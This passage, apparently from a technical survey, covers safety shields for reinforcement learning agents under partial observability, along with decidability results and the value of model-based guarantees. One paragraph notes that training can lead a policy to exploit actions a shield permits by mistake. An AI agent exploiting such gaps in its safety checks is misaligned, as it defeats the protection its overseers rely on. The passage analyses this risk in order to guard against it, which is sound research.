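If the transitions between cells come from simulation, as in *Uppaal Coshy*, the evidence is only statistical. For the bouncing ball, 10,000 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.03% of such runs fail, provided the simulator is accurate. They do not support any claim about what happens infinitely often.

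### When sensors do not reveal the state

When a policy works from camera images, the shield has to infer the model's state from them, and the images may be ambiguous or misleading. The images cannot themselves serve as the states of a graph, because a greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible values.

The standard model for an agent that cannot see the state directly is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation after each step instead of the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) builds shields that track the belief support, the set of all states the system could currently be in. For example, suppose a robot could be at either of two identical benches, one of which has a staircase to its left. The shield forbids "go left" until an observation rules out that bench.

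The shield needs only the graph to update the belief support. It lists every state that the last action could have led to and keeps those that fit the new observation. For specifications that require the agent to reach a goal while avoiding bad states, the paper proves that the support alone determines whether the agent can win with probability 1, so the exact probabilities are irrelevant.

A POMDP with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, which is more than a billion for 30 states. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) therefore searches for a large part of the winning region instead of computing all of it. A shield that keeps the agent in that part is still correct, though it may forbid some harmless actions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the task among smaller shields to limit the size of the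 belief supports each one has to track.

These shields assume that the model includes every observation a state can produce. With a learned image classifier, almost any misreading is possible, so the belief support soon contains nearly every state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead uses a finite set of labelled sensor readings to estimate how often each misreading occurs. It assumes that the designer knows how the system moves. If a classifier misreads 20 of 1,000 images, a 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

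Scarbro and Mangal use such intervals to compute a conservative set of beliefs that fit the observations so far. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe enough under all of these beliefs. With high probability over the labelled data, every allowed action meets a stated lower bound on safety over a finite horizon. Their shields improved safety over earlier methods in four case studies. The guarantee would no longer hold if conditions changed, for example if the designer labelled only images from clear days and the robot then worked in fog.

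For infinite horizons, some of the problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) collects the results for agents with unlimited memory. A coBüchi objective requires the run to visit a given set of states only finitely often.

| Objective | Can the agent succeed with probability 1? | Can it exceed a given probability? |
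|---|---|---|
| Safety | exponential time | undecidable |
| Reachability | exponential time | undecidable |
| Büchi | exponential time | undecidable |
| coBüchi | undecidable | undecidable |
| Parity | undecidable | undecidable |

"Charge infinitely often" is a Büchi objective, so an algorithm can decide whether a robot with poor sensors can achieve it with probability 1. "Eventually stop going to the workbench" is a coBüchi objective, and no general algorithm can decide the same question for coBüchi objectives. It is also a Streett objective with a single pair, in which the request is a visit to the workbench and nothing counts as a grant, so the problem is undecidable even for Streett objectives with one pair.

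One source of difficulty is that the agent may need more and more memory. If the robot cannot be sure where it is, it may have to run more tests before each move than before the last, so that mistaken visits to the workbench become rarer. If the probability of the nth mistake is at most 1/2ⁿ, then with probability 1 only finitely many mistakes happen. A fixed amount of memory would limit the number of tests and leave the same risk of a mistake every time.

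A real shield has finite memory, and with that restriction the probability-1 question becomes decidable for all parity objectives, although it takes exponential time in the worst case. The practical obstacle is then the number of belief supports.

The problem also becomes decidable when observations reveal more about the state. *Revelations* (2024) introduces a class of POMDPs in which the agent keeps regaining full knowledge of the state, as a robot might whenever it passes a marker on the floor. According to *Revealing POMDPs* (2025), the probability-1 problem for parity objectives in revealing POMDPs can be solved in exponential time. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. In these models, an algorithm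 can approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal as closely as desired. A designer can therefore make a shield easier to compute by adding sensors or markers.

### How much a guarantee about a model is worth

A shield can be valuable even if nobody can prove that its model is right. If the model includes every real outcome, the policy cannot cause a safety violation, however badly it was trained. Engineers can then focus on testing the model, which is usually much simpler than the policy and does not change when they retrain the policy. A shield can also bring large practical benefits without a formal guarantee, as it did in LunarLander, where the model was too crude to provide one.

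The benefit shrinks if training exploits gaps in the model. Reinforcement learning favours any high-reward action that the shield allows, including one it allows by mistake. An outcome missing from the model could therefore occur much more often under a trained policy than in random tests.

The argument against relying on better graph algorithms is that building the model usually takes longer than solving it. For the three robots, the figures were 86 years for building and two minutes for solving. The experiments by Brorholt and colleagues also count against relying on faster solvers. A faster solver would let them recompute the shield more often, but in three of their five environments, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 made the final policies less safe. In a fourth, the policies became safer but lost all their reward. Shields based on little data probably confined the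 agent to poor routes before it could find better ones. Unlike faster solving, more data would help here.

This argument is convincing for models learned from samples, especially for liveness, where a single outcome that nobody can rule out may empty the winning region. It is weaker when engineers know the possible outcomes from the system's design, as with a chip, a board game or a warehouse with fixed tracks. They can then write the graph directly, and solving it may be the slowest remaining step.

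Some safety rules need almost no model of the environment. "Ask for confirmation before deleting a file" concerns only the order of events that a software agent can record, and the agent can always choose not to delete, so the specification automaton is enough to enforce the rule. Enforcing "eventually finish every task" takes more than the automaton, because whether the agent can finish depends on the environment.
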